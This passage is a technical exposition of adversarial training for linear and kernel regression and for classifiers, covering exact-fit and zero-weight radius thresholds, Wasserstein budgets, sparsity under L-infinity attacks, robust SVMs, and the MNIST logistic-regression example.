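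In the three-example dataset, the columns are (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0), and the targets are (3, -2, 6). The columns' inner products with the targets are 15 and 1, and ‖y‖₁ is 11. L-infinity training therefore sets both weights to zero when ε is at least 15/11, or about 1.36. An attack of this size can subtract 15/11 from the first feature where the target is positive and add it where the target is negative. This changes the feature's column to about (-0.36, 1.36, 0.64), which is orthogonal to the targets.

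The lasso also has a finite threshold, λ = (2/n)·maxⱼ|xⱼ·y|, but it doubles if all the targets double, whereas the adversarial threshold stays the same. Ridge regression has no such threshold unless Xᵀy is zero, so it differs most visibly from L2 adversarial training at large radii.

### Exact fits at a positive radius

The behaviour at small radii is easiest to see with a single data point. Let y = 1 and let x have Euclidean length 1. Under L2 perturbations, the best weights are a multiple of x, so write w = ax. The prediction is a, and for a between 0 and 1 the worst-case absolute error is

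1 - a + εa = 1 - (1 - ε)a.

If ε is less than 1, this error falls as a increases to 1 and rises after that, so the best choice is a = 1, which fits the target exactly. If ε is greater than 1, the error is smallest at a = 0. At ε = 1, the adversary can move the input to the origin, and every a from 0 to 1 gives the same worst-case error.

At ε = 0.5, adversarial training therefore fits the point exactly, with a = 1. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5 minimizes (1 - a)² + 0.5a² and gives a = 2/3. For a general penalty λ, the ridge solution is a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks smoothly as λ grows. The adversarial training solution stays at 1 until ε reaches 1, then jumps to 0.

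With more data, suppose that there are more features than examples and that the inputs are linearly independent. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the training data exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator w̄ is the one with the smallest dual norm. Theorem 1 of Ribeiro and colleagues states that w̄ minimizes the adversarial objective for every positive radius up to

ε̄ = 1/(n·maxᵢ|αᵢ|),

and for no larger radius. The vector α maximizes α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. By convex duality, this maximum equals ‖w̄‖∗, and αᵢ measures how quickly the smallest norm that fits the data changes as target i changes.

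Ribeiro and colleagues prove the theorem with subgradients, but a short argument also shows why w̄ is optimal up to ε̄. Any weights w with residuals r fit the targets y - r exactly. The constraint on α gives

‖w‖∗ ≥ α·(y - r) = ‖w̄‖∗ - α·r ≥ ‖w̄‖∗ - MAE/ε̄.

Allowing errors in the fit can therefore reduce the norm by at most MAE/ε̄. If ε ≤ ε̄, the average worst-case absolute error, MAE + ε‖w‖∗, is at least ε‖w̄‖∗. The average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the objective is at least ε²‖w̄‖∗², its value at w̄.

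Above the threshold, leaving a residual on the example with the largest |αᵢ| lowers the objective. A small residual of size s there adds 2ε‖w̄‖∗s/n to the objective through the cross term, but it also allows a smaller norm, which reduces the objective by about 2ε²‖w̄‖∗|αᵢ|s. The reduction is larger than the increase when ε > 1/(n|αᵢ|). Stefansson and colleagues show that when several vectors α solve the maximization problem, the threshold uses the one whose largest absolute entry is smallest.

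Ridge regression and the lasso behave differently because a residual of size s adds only s²/n to their objectives. When s is small enough, this is less than the reduction in the penalty from a smaller norm, so a positive penalty leaves some error unless the targets are all zero. Ridge regression approaches the minimum L2-norm interpolator only as λ goes to zero, and a suitably computed lasso solution approaches the minimum L1-norm interpolator in the same limit.

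For L2 perturbations, Stefansson and colleagues give the closed form α = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y / √(yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y). In the dataset with targets 3 and 1, XXᵀ is the identity matrix, so α is (3, 1)/√10. The threshold is √10/6 (about 0.53) for an exact fit and √10/4 (about 0.79) for zero weights.

| Radius ε | Weights | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0.6 | (2.56, 1, 0) | (0.44, 0) |
| 0.7 | (1.97, 1, 0) | (1.03, 0) |
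| 0.8 | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 1) |

Between the thresholds, the model can fit some examples exactly but not others. Here, the first residual grows continuously from zero as the radius passes 0.53, so the solution does not always jump from an exact fit to zero weights.

The threshold can be very small when similar inputs have different targets. Suppose two inputs are (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, -0.1, 0), with targets 1 and -1. The minimum L2-norm interpolator is (0, 10, 0), and ε̄ is 0.1, half the distance between the inputs. At that radius the adversary can move both inputs to the same point, where every model makes the same prediction for both. The threshold for zero weights is also 0.1.

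Ribeiro and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with n = 60 examples, d = 200 independent Gaussian features and noisy targets. They repeated the simulation five times and compared L2 adversarial training with ridge regression and L-infinity adversarial training with the lasso. As they weakened the penalties, the training error of ridge regression and the lasso fell gradually toward zero, while that of both adversarial methods dropped abruptly to zero at the computed ε̄. They found the same transition in other simulations and on real data, including the wheat genomes.

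An exact fit also reproduces the noise in the targets, so it may predict poorly. In the wheat data with 1,000 features, the lasso and L-infinity training, both with well-chosen penalties, predicted new lines significantly better than the minimum L1-norm interpolator. With more features, the three methods performed similarly.

The theorem also helps explain when interpolators are robust. For any weights, an attack of radius ε on new inputs raises the root-mean-square error by at most ε‖w‖∗, and w̄ has the smallest dual norm of all exact fits. When Ribeiro and colleagues added features in the simulations with 60 examples, ε̄ grew and the interpolators became more robust to attacks in the matching norm. The guarantee is weaker if the norms do not match. An L-infinity attack on the minimum L2-norm interpolator can raise the error by up to ε‖w̄‖₁, which can be √d times as large as ε‖w̄‖₂.

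### Sharing the budget between examples

Stefansson and colleagues use Wasserstein distances to describe a range of budgets, with a separate budget for each example at one end and a root-mean-square budget at the other. A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The distance of order k measures this by the k-th root of the average k-th power of the distances moved, and the distance of infinite order by the largest distance moved.

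They let the adversary replace the training data with any distribution within distance ε of it, a set called a Wasserstein ball. The adversary can move the inputs but not the targets. For every order k from 2 to infinity, they prove that the worst-case mean squared error is

the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖∗)² over budgets tᵢ ≥ 0 with (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢᵏ ≤ εᵏ.

For infinite order, the constraint becomes tᵢ ≤ ε for every example, which is ordinary adversarial training. Order 2 is the root-mean-square budget, which leads to the square-root lasso under L-infinity perturbations. At orders between 2 and infinity, examples with larger residuals receive more of the budget, but it is divided more evenly than at order 2.

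Orders below 2 do not give a useful problem. The adversary could move a tiny share of the probability very far and stay within its limit, and the squared error would grow without bound unless the weights were zero.

Both thresholds exist for every order from 2 to infinity. Zero weights are optimal once ε reaches the norm of (1/n)Xᵀy divided by an average size of the targets. This average is the root-mean-square target for order 2, the mean absolute target for infinite order, and another power mean for orders in between. The root-mean-square is the largest of these averages, so this threshold is lowest for order 2.

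For every order above 2, the model fits the data exactly up to the same threshold ε̄ as in adversarial training. When all residuals are zero, the worst-case error is ‖w‖∗² times the average of tᵢ², and the adversary's only optimal choice for these orders is to give every example the budget ε. For order 2, every division that uses the full budget gives the same error. If a residual appears, the adversary can then concentrate its budget on that example, so residuals raise the worst-case error more than they do for higher orders. With order 2, the model therefore fits the data exactly up to a radius of 1/(√n‖α‖₂), which is at least as large as ε̄.

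In the dataset with targets 3 and 1, order 2 gives an exact fit up to ε = 1/√2, or about 0.71, and zero weights above that. With separate budgets, the weights shrink gradually as ε rises from 0.53 to 0.79.

Stefansson and colleagues checked the thresholds in a simulation with 30 examples, 60 features and L-infinity perturbations. The training error fell to the limit of numerical precision at the same radius for orders 3, 6 and infinity, and at a larger radius for order 2. The weights became zero at a different radius for each order, as predicted.

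The choice of order seems to matter less for accuracy. The upper bounds on prediction error at the training inputs shrink at the same rates for every order, and the errors in further simulations with orders 2, 3, 6 and infinity followed those rates. Because these are only upper bounds, one order could still predict much better than another on some datasets.

### Ridge penalties that adapt to the residuals

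The iterative solver for adversarial training shows the changing penalty explicitly. It uses the identity

(a + b)² = the smallest value of a²/η + b²/(1 - η) over 0 < η < 1,

which holds for positive a and b, with the minimum at η = a/(a + b). Applied to the worst-case error on each example, the identity replaces the product of |rᵢ| and ‖w‖∗ with separate squared terms. For L-infinity perturbations, Ribeiro and colleagues also split ‖w‖₁ into the contributions of the individual features. With the values of η fixed, the remaining problem is a weighted ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution. The solver alternates between computing η from the current weights and solving this regression.

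Written with averages over the examples, each regression minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ(yᵢ - w·xᵢ)² + Σⱼ γⱼwⱼ².

The solver computes the coefficients uᵢ and γⱼ from the previous weights and residuals:

uᵢ = 1 + ε‖w‖₁/|rᵢ| and γⱼ = ε(MAE + ε‖w‖₁)/|wⱼ|.

An example with a small residual has a large uᵢ, which pushes its residual further toward zero. A feature with a small weight has a large γⱼ, which pushes the weight toward zero. All the γⱼ contain the average worst-case error, MAE + ε‖w‖₁, as a factor, so the penalty on every feature weakens as that error falls.

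For the three-example dataset with w = (2, -1) and ε = 0.1, the coefficients uᵢ are 1.15, 1.3 and 1.15, and the ridge penalties on the two features are about 0.10 and 0.20. The solver adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, since residuals and weights often become zero. When there are more features than examples, each step can solve a system of n equations instead of d.

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear models. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their transformed features φ(x), of which there may be infinitely many. A kernel model f can be nonlinear in x, but it is linear in φ(x), so the dual-norm argument applies if the adversary perturbs φ(x) instead of x. The worst-case squared error on an example is then (|y - f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is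 the norm of the model's weights on the transformed features.

The formula is exact for perturbations of φ(x), but it is only an upper bound for perturbations of x, because most changes to φ(x) cannot be produced by changing x. For the Gaussian kernel exp(-‖x - x'‖₂²), moving an input by 0.1 moves φ(x) by about 0.14. Training with a radius of 0.15 in the transformed space therefore minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss over all input changes of length up to 0.1.

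The solver again repeats a weighted ridge regression, now with a single penalty,

λ = ε² + ε·MAE/‖f‖.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and ‖f‖ = 2. The penalty is 0.01 when the fit is exact, 0.06 when the mean absolute residual is 1, and 0.21 when noisier data raise the mean absolute residual to 4.

In ordinary kernel ridge regression, the best λ depends on how large the noise is relative to the function being learned, and practitioners usually choose it by cross-validation, comparing several values on held-out data. Ribeiro and colleagues prove error bounds for a radius chosen without knowing the noise level. In their simulations with one smooth and one non-smooth target function, a default radius gave results similar to cross-validated ridge regression. The default radius shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, so it suits prediction on unperturbed inputs but not defence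 against attacks of a fixed size, which needs a radius that does not shrink.

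## Sparse weights from L-infinity training

L-infinity training often sets weights to exactly zero, as the lasso does. Whether a weight is zero depends on how strongly its feature correlates with the errors that remain after the attack. The same condition indicates how large the radius should be and how reliably the method finds the relevant features.

### When a weight stays at zero

Let aᵢ = |rᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁ be the worst-case absolute error on example i, so that L-infinity training minimizes the average of aᵢ². Suppose wⱼ is zero and we raise it to a small positive value t. The absolute residual |rᵢ| falls by t·sign(rᵢ)xᵢⱼ, while ε‖w‖₁ grows by εt. To first order, the objective changes by

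(2t/n)(ε Σᵢ aᵢ - Σᵢ aᵢ·sign(rᵢ)xᵢⱼ).

Lowering wⱼ to -t instead reverses the sign of the second sum. Neither change reduces the objective if

|Σᵢ aᵢ·sign(rᵢ)xᵢⱼ| ≤ ε Σᵢ aᵢ.

This is the zero-weight condition, which also follows from the optimality conditions of Ribeiro and colleagues. A feature with a nonzero weight satisfies the condition with equality. If a residual rᵢ is zero, sign(rᵢ) stands for some number between -1 and 1, and that number must be the same for every feature.

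The product aᵢ·sign(rᵢ) is the residual of example i after the attack. The left side therefore measures how strongly feature j correlates with the attacked residuals. The right side is the most the adversary can change this sum by moving each xᵢⱼ by up to ε. As in the robustness account of the lasso, a feature gets zero weight if an allowed perturbation could make it useless.

The condition compares ε with the feature's values, so the result depends on the feature's units. A feature whose absolute values are all below ε gets zero weight, however well it predicts the target. Practitioners therefore usually rescale the features to a common spread before training.

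Take four examples with a strong feature x₁ = (1, 1, -1, -1), a weak feature x₂ = (1, -1, 1, -1) and targets y = (19, -1, -15, -3). Least squares gives the weights (9, 2). L-infinity training with ε = 0.5 gives (4, 0), which we can check as follows:

- The residuals are (15, -5, -11, 1), and ε‖w‖₁ is 2.
- The worst-case errors aᵢ are 17, 7, 13 and 3, which add up to 40, so the right side of the condition is 20.
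- For the strong feature, the sum on the left is 17 - 7 + 13 - 3 = 20, as a positive weight requires.
- For the weak feature, it is 17 + 7 - 13 - 3 = 8, so the weight stays at zero.

The table compares L-infinity and L2 training on these data.

| Radius ε | L-infinity training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (9, 2) | (9, 2) |
| 0.1 | (8.11, 1.11) | (8.14, 1.81) |
| 0.25 | (6.59, 0) | (6.63, 1.47) |
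| 0.5 | (4, 0) | (4.08, 0.91) |

L-infinity training removes the weak feature at a radius of about 0.21 and the strong one at about 0.95. L2 training shrinks both weights by the same factor here, so it keeps the weak feature for as long as it keeps the strong one.

### The diabetes data

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients. It has ten variables: age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. The target measures how far the disease has progressed.

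L-infinity training at many radii and the lasso at many values of λ gave almost indistinguishable curves when the ten coefficients were plotted against the L1 norm of the weights. In both methods, variables entered the model one after another as the penalty weakened. L2 training and ridge regression also gave curves similar to each other, except at large radii.

Plotting against the norm matches each adversarial solution with the lasso solution of the same norm. The agreement shows that the two methods produce nearly the same models on these data, but it does not show which radius corresponds to which λ. Unlike the lasso, adversarial training can fit the training data exactly at small radii, but this dataset does not test that difference because it has 44 times as many patients as variables.

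### Choosing the radius without knowing the noise

As with the square-root lasso, we can tune L-infinity training without knowing how noisy the targets are. Suppose that y = Xβ + ξ, where β contains the true weights and ξ the noise. Theorem 2 of Ribeiro and colleagues states that if

ε > 3‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁,

then the fitted weights ŵ satisfy

(1/n)‖X(ŵ - β)‖₂² ≤ 8ε‖β‖₁(‖ξ‖₁/n + 10ε‖β‖₁).

The left side is the prediction error, the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and the noise-free targets at the training inputs. For the lasso, the corresponding requirement is λ > 3‖Xᵀξ‖∞/n, and the bound is 8λ‖β‖₁.

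If the noise doubles, the lasso's λ must double too. The required ε stays the same, because the noise appears in both the numerator and the denominator of ‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁. This ratio is the radius at which L-infinity training would set every weight to zero if the targets were pure noise. The theorem requires three times that radius.

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the features are bounded by M, a radius proportional to M√(log d/n) is large enough with high probability, while the lasso needs λ proportional to σM√(log d/n). With these choices and fixed β, both methods have prediction error at most of order σM√(log d/n), so the noise level affects the accuracy of L-infinity training but not the choice of radius.

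Ribeiro and colleagues point out that adversarial training, unlike the square-root lasso, minimizes a sum of squared terms, one for each example.

The theorem's constants are too conservative to use directly. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 independent features, each with standard deviation 1, the ratio is typically about 0.16. Three times that ratio is almost half a standard deviation of every feature, and training against a perturbation that large could remove many useful features.

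The true noise is unknown, but its scale cancels in the ratio, so simulated noise can replace it. On the wheat genomes, Ribeiro and colleagues drew a random Gaussian vector, used it to compute the ratio, and set the radius proportional to the result. L-infinity training with this radius predicted the trait about as well as the lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation.

The wheat data also give some evidence that the L1 norm suits this problem. With many genetic features, the minimum L1-norm interpolator predicted better than the minimum L2-norm interpolator.

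With enough examples, a radius chosen this way is too large to produce an exact fit. An exact fit reproduces the noise, so its prediction error is about σ² however many examples there are. Theorem 2 bounds the prediction error for such a radius, and this bound shrinks toward zero as n grows, eventually falling below σ².

### A faster rate when few features matter

The bound in Theorem 2 shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and the theorem does not assume that any true weights are zero. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (Xie and Huo, 2024) proves that if only s of the d true weights are nonzero, the prediction error of L-infinity training is at most of order s·log d/n, with high probability. Halving this bound takes about twice as many examples, compared with four times as many for the bound in Theorem 2.

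Their result requires several conditions:

- There are more features than examples, and the noise is independent and Gaussian.
- The root-mean-square value of each feature is at most 1.
- The noise level and the L2 norm of the true weights stay below fixed limits.
- The features satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition.

The last condition ensures that clearly different sparse models make different predictions. Let v be the difference between two weight vectors, and suppose its L1 norm outside some set of at most s features is at most three times its L1 norm inside the set. The condition requires ‖Xv‖₂/√n to be at least a fixed positive multiple of ‖v‖₂ for every such v. Two identical features violate it, because moving weight from one to the other changes v but not the predictions.

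The radius in the proof is between five and six times √(log d/n) and again does not depend on the noise level. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 features it exceeds 0.5, so this theorem is also a better guide to how the radius should scale than to how large it should be.

No method can achieve a rate that is better by more than a logarithmic factor for every set of s-sparse true weights. The lasso and the square-root lasso already had this guarantee, so adversarial training only matches them. Xie and Huo's bound contains the larger of the noise term and the squared L2 norm of the true weights, so once the noise is small compared with the weights, reducing it further does not improve the bound.

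The same paper studies features that belong to groups, such as genes that act together. The adversary gets a separate L2 budget for each group instead of one for each feature. With equal budgets, the dual norm is the sum of the L2 norms of the groups' weights, so training tends to keep or remove whole groups. Xie and Huo prove a better error bound for this method when the relevant features are concentrated in a few groups.

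### How often irrelevant features get zero weight

A model can predict well and still give irrelevant features nonzero weights. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2025) studies which weights are exactly zero as n grows with d fixed. The theory covers linear and logistic regression, among other models, and lets the radius shrink as a power of n.

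The zero-weight condition shows why it matters how fast ε shrinks as n grows. Take linear regression with an irrelevant feature that has mean zero and is independent of the noise and the other features. The left side of the condition is a sum of n terms with random signs, so its typical size grows like √n. The right side grows like nε. Both sides grow at the same rate if ε = κ/√n for some constant κ.

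Xie and Huo prove that, at this rate, irrelevant features have a positive probability of getting exactly zero weight in the limit. If the features are independent and Gaussian with variance 1, this probability for each one is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within 0.8κ of zero, which again doesn't depend on the noise level.

For κ = 1 this probability is about 57.5%, so the chance of removing seven irrelevant features at once is only about 2%. For κ = 3 the chance is about 98% for one feature and 89% for all seven. A larger κ also shrinks each relevant weight more, by about 0.8κσ/√n. At any fixed κ, the chance of finding exactly the right features stays below 1, so L-infinity training does not select variables consistently at this rate.

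If the radius shrinks faster than 1/√n, the weights have the same distribution in the limit as without adversarial training, and irrelevant features almost never get exactly zero weight.

If the radius shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the adversary's effect on the weights outweighs the sampling noise, and the suitably scaled errors in the weights approach a nonrandom limit. This limit can be zero, so Xie and Huo's proof does not support their conclusion that exact zeros are then impossible and that only the 1/√n rate recovers sparsity.

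In the example with independent features, it is zero. Since nε grows faster than √n, the condition holds with probability approaching 1, and the method removes the irrelevant features while shrinking the relevant weights by an amount proportional to ε. When features are correlated, the method can fail in the same way as the lasso. Shrinking a relevant feature's weight leaves part of that feature's signal in the residuals, and an irrelevant feature that correlates with this signal may get a nonzero weight however large the sample is.

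Perturbations bounded in an Lp norm with p strictly between 1 and infinity don't produce these exact zeros. As long as some true weights are nonzero, the dual norm is smooth where an irrelevant weight crosses zero. At the 1/√n rate, the attack therefore only shifts the normal distribution of the weights, which gives zero probability to any single value, including zero.

### A larger budget for weak features

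Xie and Huo's remedy has two steps. They first fit the model without an adversary to get preliminary weights w̃. They then run L-infinity training with a separate budget of ε/|w̃ⱼ| for each feature, so the penalty uses Σⱼ |wⱼ|/|w̃ⱼ| instead of ‖w‖₁. The adaptive lasso, an older method, changes the lasso penalty in the same way.

In the example with least-squares weights 9 and 2, ordinary L-infinity training has shrunk the strong weight to 7 by the time it removes the weak feature. The two-step method has shrunk it only to 8.56 when it removes the weak feature, with a budget of about 0.05 for the strong feature and 0.24 for the weak one.

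For an irrelevant feature, w̃ⱼ is of order 1/√n, so its budget is of order ε√n. This is large enough to remove the feature if ε shrinks more slowly than 1/n. For a relevant feature, w̃ⱼ approaches the true weight, so the budget stays proportional to ε. The shrinkage is then negligible compared with the sampling noise if ε shrinks faster than 1/√n.

A rate between the two, such as ε = 1/n^(2/3), achieves both. Xie and Huo prove that the method then finds exactly the relevant features with probability approaching 1. In the limit, the relevant weights are as accurate as if we had known in advance which features to use.

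The tests used simulated data with ten independent Gaussian features. Three features were relevant in linear regression and two in logistic regression. The table gives the L2 distance between the fitted and true weights.

| Method and radius | Linear, n = 100 | Linear, n = 1,000 | Logistic, n = 1,000 | Logistic, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 1/n^(1/3) | 0.567 | 0.242 | 0.122 | 0.092 |
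| L-infinity, 1/√n | 0.241 | 0.050 | 0.189 | 0.032 |
| L-infinity, 1/n | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.316 | 0.082 |
| Two-step, 1/n^(2/3) | 0.161 | 0.025 | 0.181 | 0.014 |

The two-step method had the smallest error in the larger samples. In linear regression, the radius 1/n gave more accurate weights than 1/√n at all six sample sizes tested, although it did not remove the irrelevant features. The best radius for sparsity is therefore not always the best for accuracy.

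The two-step method also needs a reasonable preliminary fit. With 100 training examples from the California housing data, which has eight features, its mean squared test error was 0.638, while ordinary L-infinity training had an error of 0.380 or less at all three radii. With 1,500 examples, the two-step method had the lowest error, 0.321, only slightly below the 0.323 of the best ordinary version.

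The changed budgets also weaken the method as a defence. An attacker who can change every feature equally gains most from the features with large weights, which get the smallest budgets in training.

### Weak features in classifiers

In an earlier paper, *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyzed how the weights of one-layer classifiers, including logistic regression, change during training. They shifted each feature so that its mean was m in one class and -m in the other, and called |m| the feature's strength.

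Suppose a feature is independent of the others within each class and has a nonzero weight wⱼ. Their Theorem 3.1 implies that one step of stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes |wⱼ| on average by at most

q(m·sign(wⱼ) - ε),

where q is the average slope of the worst-case loss. With ε = 0.1, a feature of strength 0.05 therefore loses at least 0.05q of its absolute weight in an average step. For a feature of strength 0.5 whose weight has the correct sign, the bound allows growth of up to 0.4q.

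Chalasani and colleagues studied a single training step because they considered the final weights too difficult to analyze. For a feature of this kind, however, the conditions for a minimum show when the final weight is zero. If the feature's weight is zero, the slope of the loss on an example does not depend on the feature once we know the class, so the classification version of the zero-weight condition becomes |m|q ≤ εq. With unlimited data, the feature gets zero weight if its strength |m| is at most ε.

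They also measured how many features contribute noticeably to a prediction, using Integrated Gradients. This method takes the difference between a model's output on the actual input and its output on a baseline input, and divides that difference among the features. In a one-layer model, a feature with zero weight gets no share. In logistic regression on mushroom and spam data, L1 regularization concentrated the contributions on few features almost as well as L-infinity training did.

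In convolutional networks trained on images of digits and clothing, L-infinity training concentrated the contributions much more than L1 regularization did at comparable accuracy. A later result by Xie and Huo helps explain the difference. For small ε and a smooth loss, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε times the dual norm of its gradient with respect to the input. In a linear model this gradient is a multiple of w, but in a deep network it depends on all the layers and can have many near-zero entries even if few weights are close to zero.

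More recent evidence also suggests that adversarially trained deep networks rely on fewer inputs. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) looks for small sets of pixels that guarantee a network's prediction even if the other pixels change within set limits. On handwritten digits, these sets tended to be smaller for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one. This is limited evidence of sparsity, because a network that resists small changes needs fewer fixed pixels even if it uses as many pixels as an ordinary network.

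## Classification with hinge and logistic losses

In classification, the attack subtracts ε‖w‖∗ from the margin y(w·x) of every example. For a loss that depends only on the margin and falls as it grows, adversarial training therefore minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(yᵢ(w·xᵢ) - ε‖w‖∗).

Every margin falls by the same amount, but the increase in loss varies across examples. It can be close to zero for an example that the model classifies correctly with a large margin.

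### A penalty that fades at large margins

For an example with margin m, the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(-m)). The hinge loss is max(0, 1 - m), which is zero when m is at least 1 and rises by one for each unit m falls below 1. The table shows how much each loss rises when ε‖w‖∗ is 0.5.

| Margin before the attack | Margin after the attack | Increase in logistic loss | Increase in hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
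| -3 | -3.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.004 | 0 |

When the adversary reduces the margin by 0.5, the logistic loss rises from 0.474 to 0.693 at an original margin of 0.5, but only from 0.007 to 0.011 at an original margin of 5. A penalty of 0.5 added outside the loss would increase the objective by 0.5 whatever the margin.

If the norm grows slightly and the clean margins stay the same, the average logistic loss rises by εp per unit of norm, where p is the average probability the model assigns to the wrong label after the attack. For a single example, this probability is 0.5 at an attacked margin of 0 and about 0.01 at an attacked margin of 4.5. For the hinge loss, p is the share of examples with attacked margins below 1. The whole penalty can disappear in classification, whereas in regression even a perfect fit leaves the squared penalty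 ε²‖w‖∗².

The exponential loss, exp(-m), closely resembles the logistic loss at large margins and has a simple relation to an explicit penalty. Let L(w) be the average exponential loss without an attack. The attack multiplies the loss of every example by exp(ε‖w‖∗), so minimizing the worst case is the same as minimizing its logarithm,

log L(w) + ε‖w‖∗.

If ŵ minimizes this expression, it also minimizes L(w) + λ‖w‖∗ with λ = ε·L(ŵ). As with the square-root lasso, the matching λ shrinks as the fit improves. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that such a λ exists whenever ε is too large for any classifier to get every training example right under attack. For the logistic loss, the attack also changes the relative influence of the examples, so an explicit penalty generally gives different weights.

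For all three losses, adversarial training again sets every weight to zero when ε is at least ‖(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖, in the norm that limits the perturbations. This threshold is the same as in regression with targets of +1 and -1. If the two classes are the same size, it is half the distance between their mean inputs, so the adversary can move both means to the same point.

### Support vector machines and a shared budget

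A support vector machine (SVM) minimizes the sum of the hinge losses plus a penalty on the norm of the weights, which stays outside the loss. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found an adversary that produces exactly this penalty. Instead of having a separate budget for each example, the adversary has one total budget c for all of them:

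‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c.

Suppose also that the data are not separable, so that every w gives at least one training example a margin of zero or less. Then, for every w,

worst-case sum of hinge losses = ordinary sum of hinge losses + c‖w‖∗.

With L2 perturbations, minimizing the worst-case loss gives an SVM with an L2 penalty. The standard SVM squares this norm, but both versions give the same set of solutions as the penalty strength varies. With L-infinity perturbations, the result is an SVM with an L1 penalty, which can remove features as the lasso does.

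The proof uses the fact that the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. A perturbation of size tᵢ lowers the margin of example i by at most tᵢ‖w‖∗, so the total loss increases by at most c‖w‖∗. The adversary reaches this bound by applying the whole budget to an example with a margin of zero or less. The hinge loss of that example rises by one for each unit of lost margin, so it increases by exactly c‖w‖∗.

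For example, let w = (2, -1) and let three examples have margins of 2, 0.4 and -0.5. Their hinge losses are 0, 0.6 and 1.5, for a sum of 2.1. Under L-infinity perturbations with c = 0.3, c‖w‖₁ is 0.9. Applying the whole budget to the third example raises the sum to 3.0, in line with the theorem. Giving each example a third of the budget raises it only to 2.7, because the first example still has a margin above 1 and therefore zero loss.

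If each example had its own budget of 0.3, the sum would rise to 3.9, because each of the two examples with an attacked margin below 1 would add 0.9. The strength of the penalty would then depend on the number of such examples, which changes with w. With a shared budget, the adversary gains nothing by attacking more than one example, so the strength is always c.

Xu and colleagues also argue that separate budgets are too pessimistic for noisy data. To cover every perturbation that a shared budget of c allows, each of the n examples needs its own budget of c. The total is then nc, which can make the penalty n times as strong. Random errors rarely harm every example at once, which may be why ordinary norm penalties often work better on noisy data than training with separate budgets. Separate budgets are more realistic if an attacker can alter every input that the classifier receives.

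When the data are separable, c‖w‖∗ can exceed the increase in loss that the adversary can cause. With the same w and c but margins of 2, 1.5 and 1.6, the adversary does best by lowering the smallest margin to 0.6. This raises the loss by only 0.4 instead of 0.9, because the hinge loss stays at zero until the margin falls below 1. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct inputs, so its penalty is in general only an upper bound on the effect of the attack.

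The logistic loss always rises more slowly than the margin falls, so a shared budget adds less than c‖w‖∗. A Wasserstein ball of order 1 restores the full penalty. It can be used here because the hinge and logistic losses grow only linearly, unlike the squared loss. For both, the worst-case average loss over a ball of radius ε is the ordinary average loss plus ε‖w‖∗, even on separable data.

The theorem also suggests how to choose c. If we know the distribution of the total error in the inputs, minimizing the expected worst case leads to a penalty with c equal to the mean total error.

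Xu and colleagues use the same idea to bound the test error by treating the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. They pair test examples with nearby training examples that have the same label. As both sets grow, the share of unpaired test examples goes to zero, and the norm penalty bounds the extra loss on the paired ones.

### Handwritten threes and sevens

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made early and influential use of the margin formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that linearity can make a model vulnerable to tiny perturbations, and tested this with logistic regression on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their model misclassified 1.6% of the images when distinguishing threes from sevens. After an L-infinity attack with ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, it misclassified 99%. For 99% of the images, 0.25‖w‖₁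 was therefore at least as large as the margin.

The adversarial objective printed in the paper mistakenly multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by the label, so the attack would lower the loss on examples labelled -1. The correct objective subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every margin.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that a human observer would not connect the perturbation with threes and sevens. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputes this because the weights point roughly from the mean image of one digit to that of the other, so a perturbation along them is visible and has a clear meaning. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) revisits the task with an L2 penalty and weights that start from the difference between the two mean images, and also rejects linearity as the explanation for adversarial examples. These objections concern why deep networks are vulnerable,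 so they do not affect the margin formula, which is exact for logistic regression.

Goodfellow and colleagues also compared adversarial training with L1 weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖₁ outside the loss. They pointed out that weight decay is more pessimistic because its penalty remains when the margins are large. They tested both methods on all ten digits using maxout networks, a type of deep network. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results, but weight decay on the first layer with λ = 0.0025 left the training error above 5%. Smaller values of λ let the network learn but did not improve its performance on new images.

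In a linear model, a suitable λ could plausibly be a hundred times smaller than ε. If the average probability of the wrong label after the attack is 1%, an attack with ε = 0.25 adds only 0.0025 to the loss per unit of norm. Deep networks give a further reason for a small λ, because L1 weight decay penalizes the weights as if a single perturbation could align with those of many units at once, which it usually cannot.

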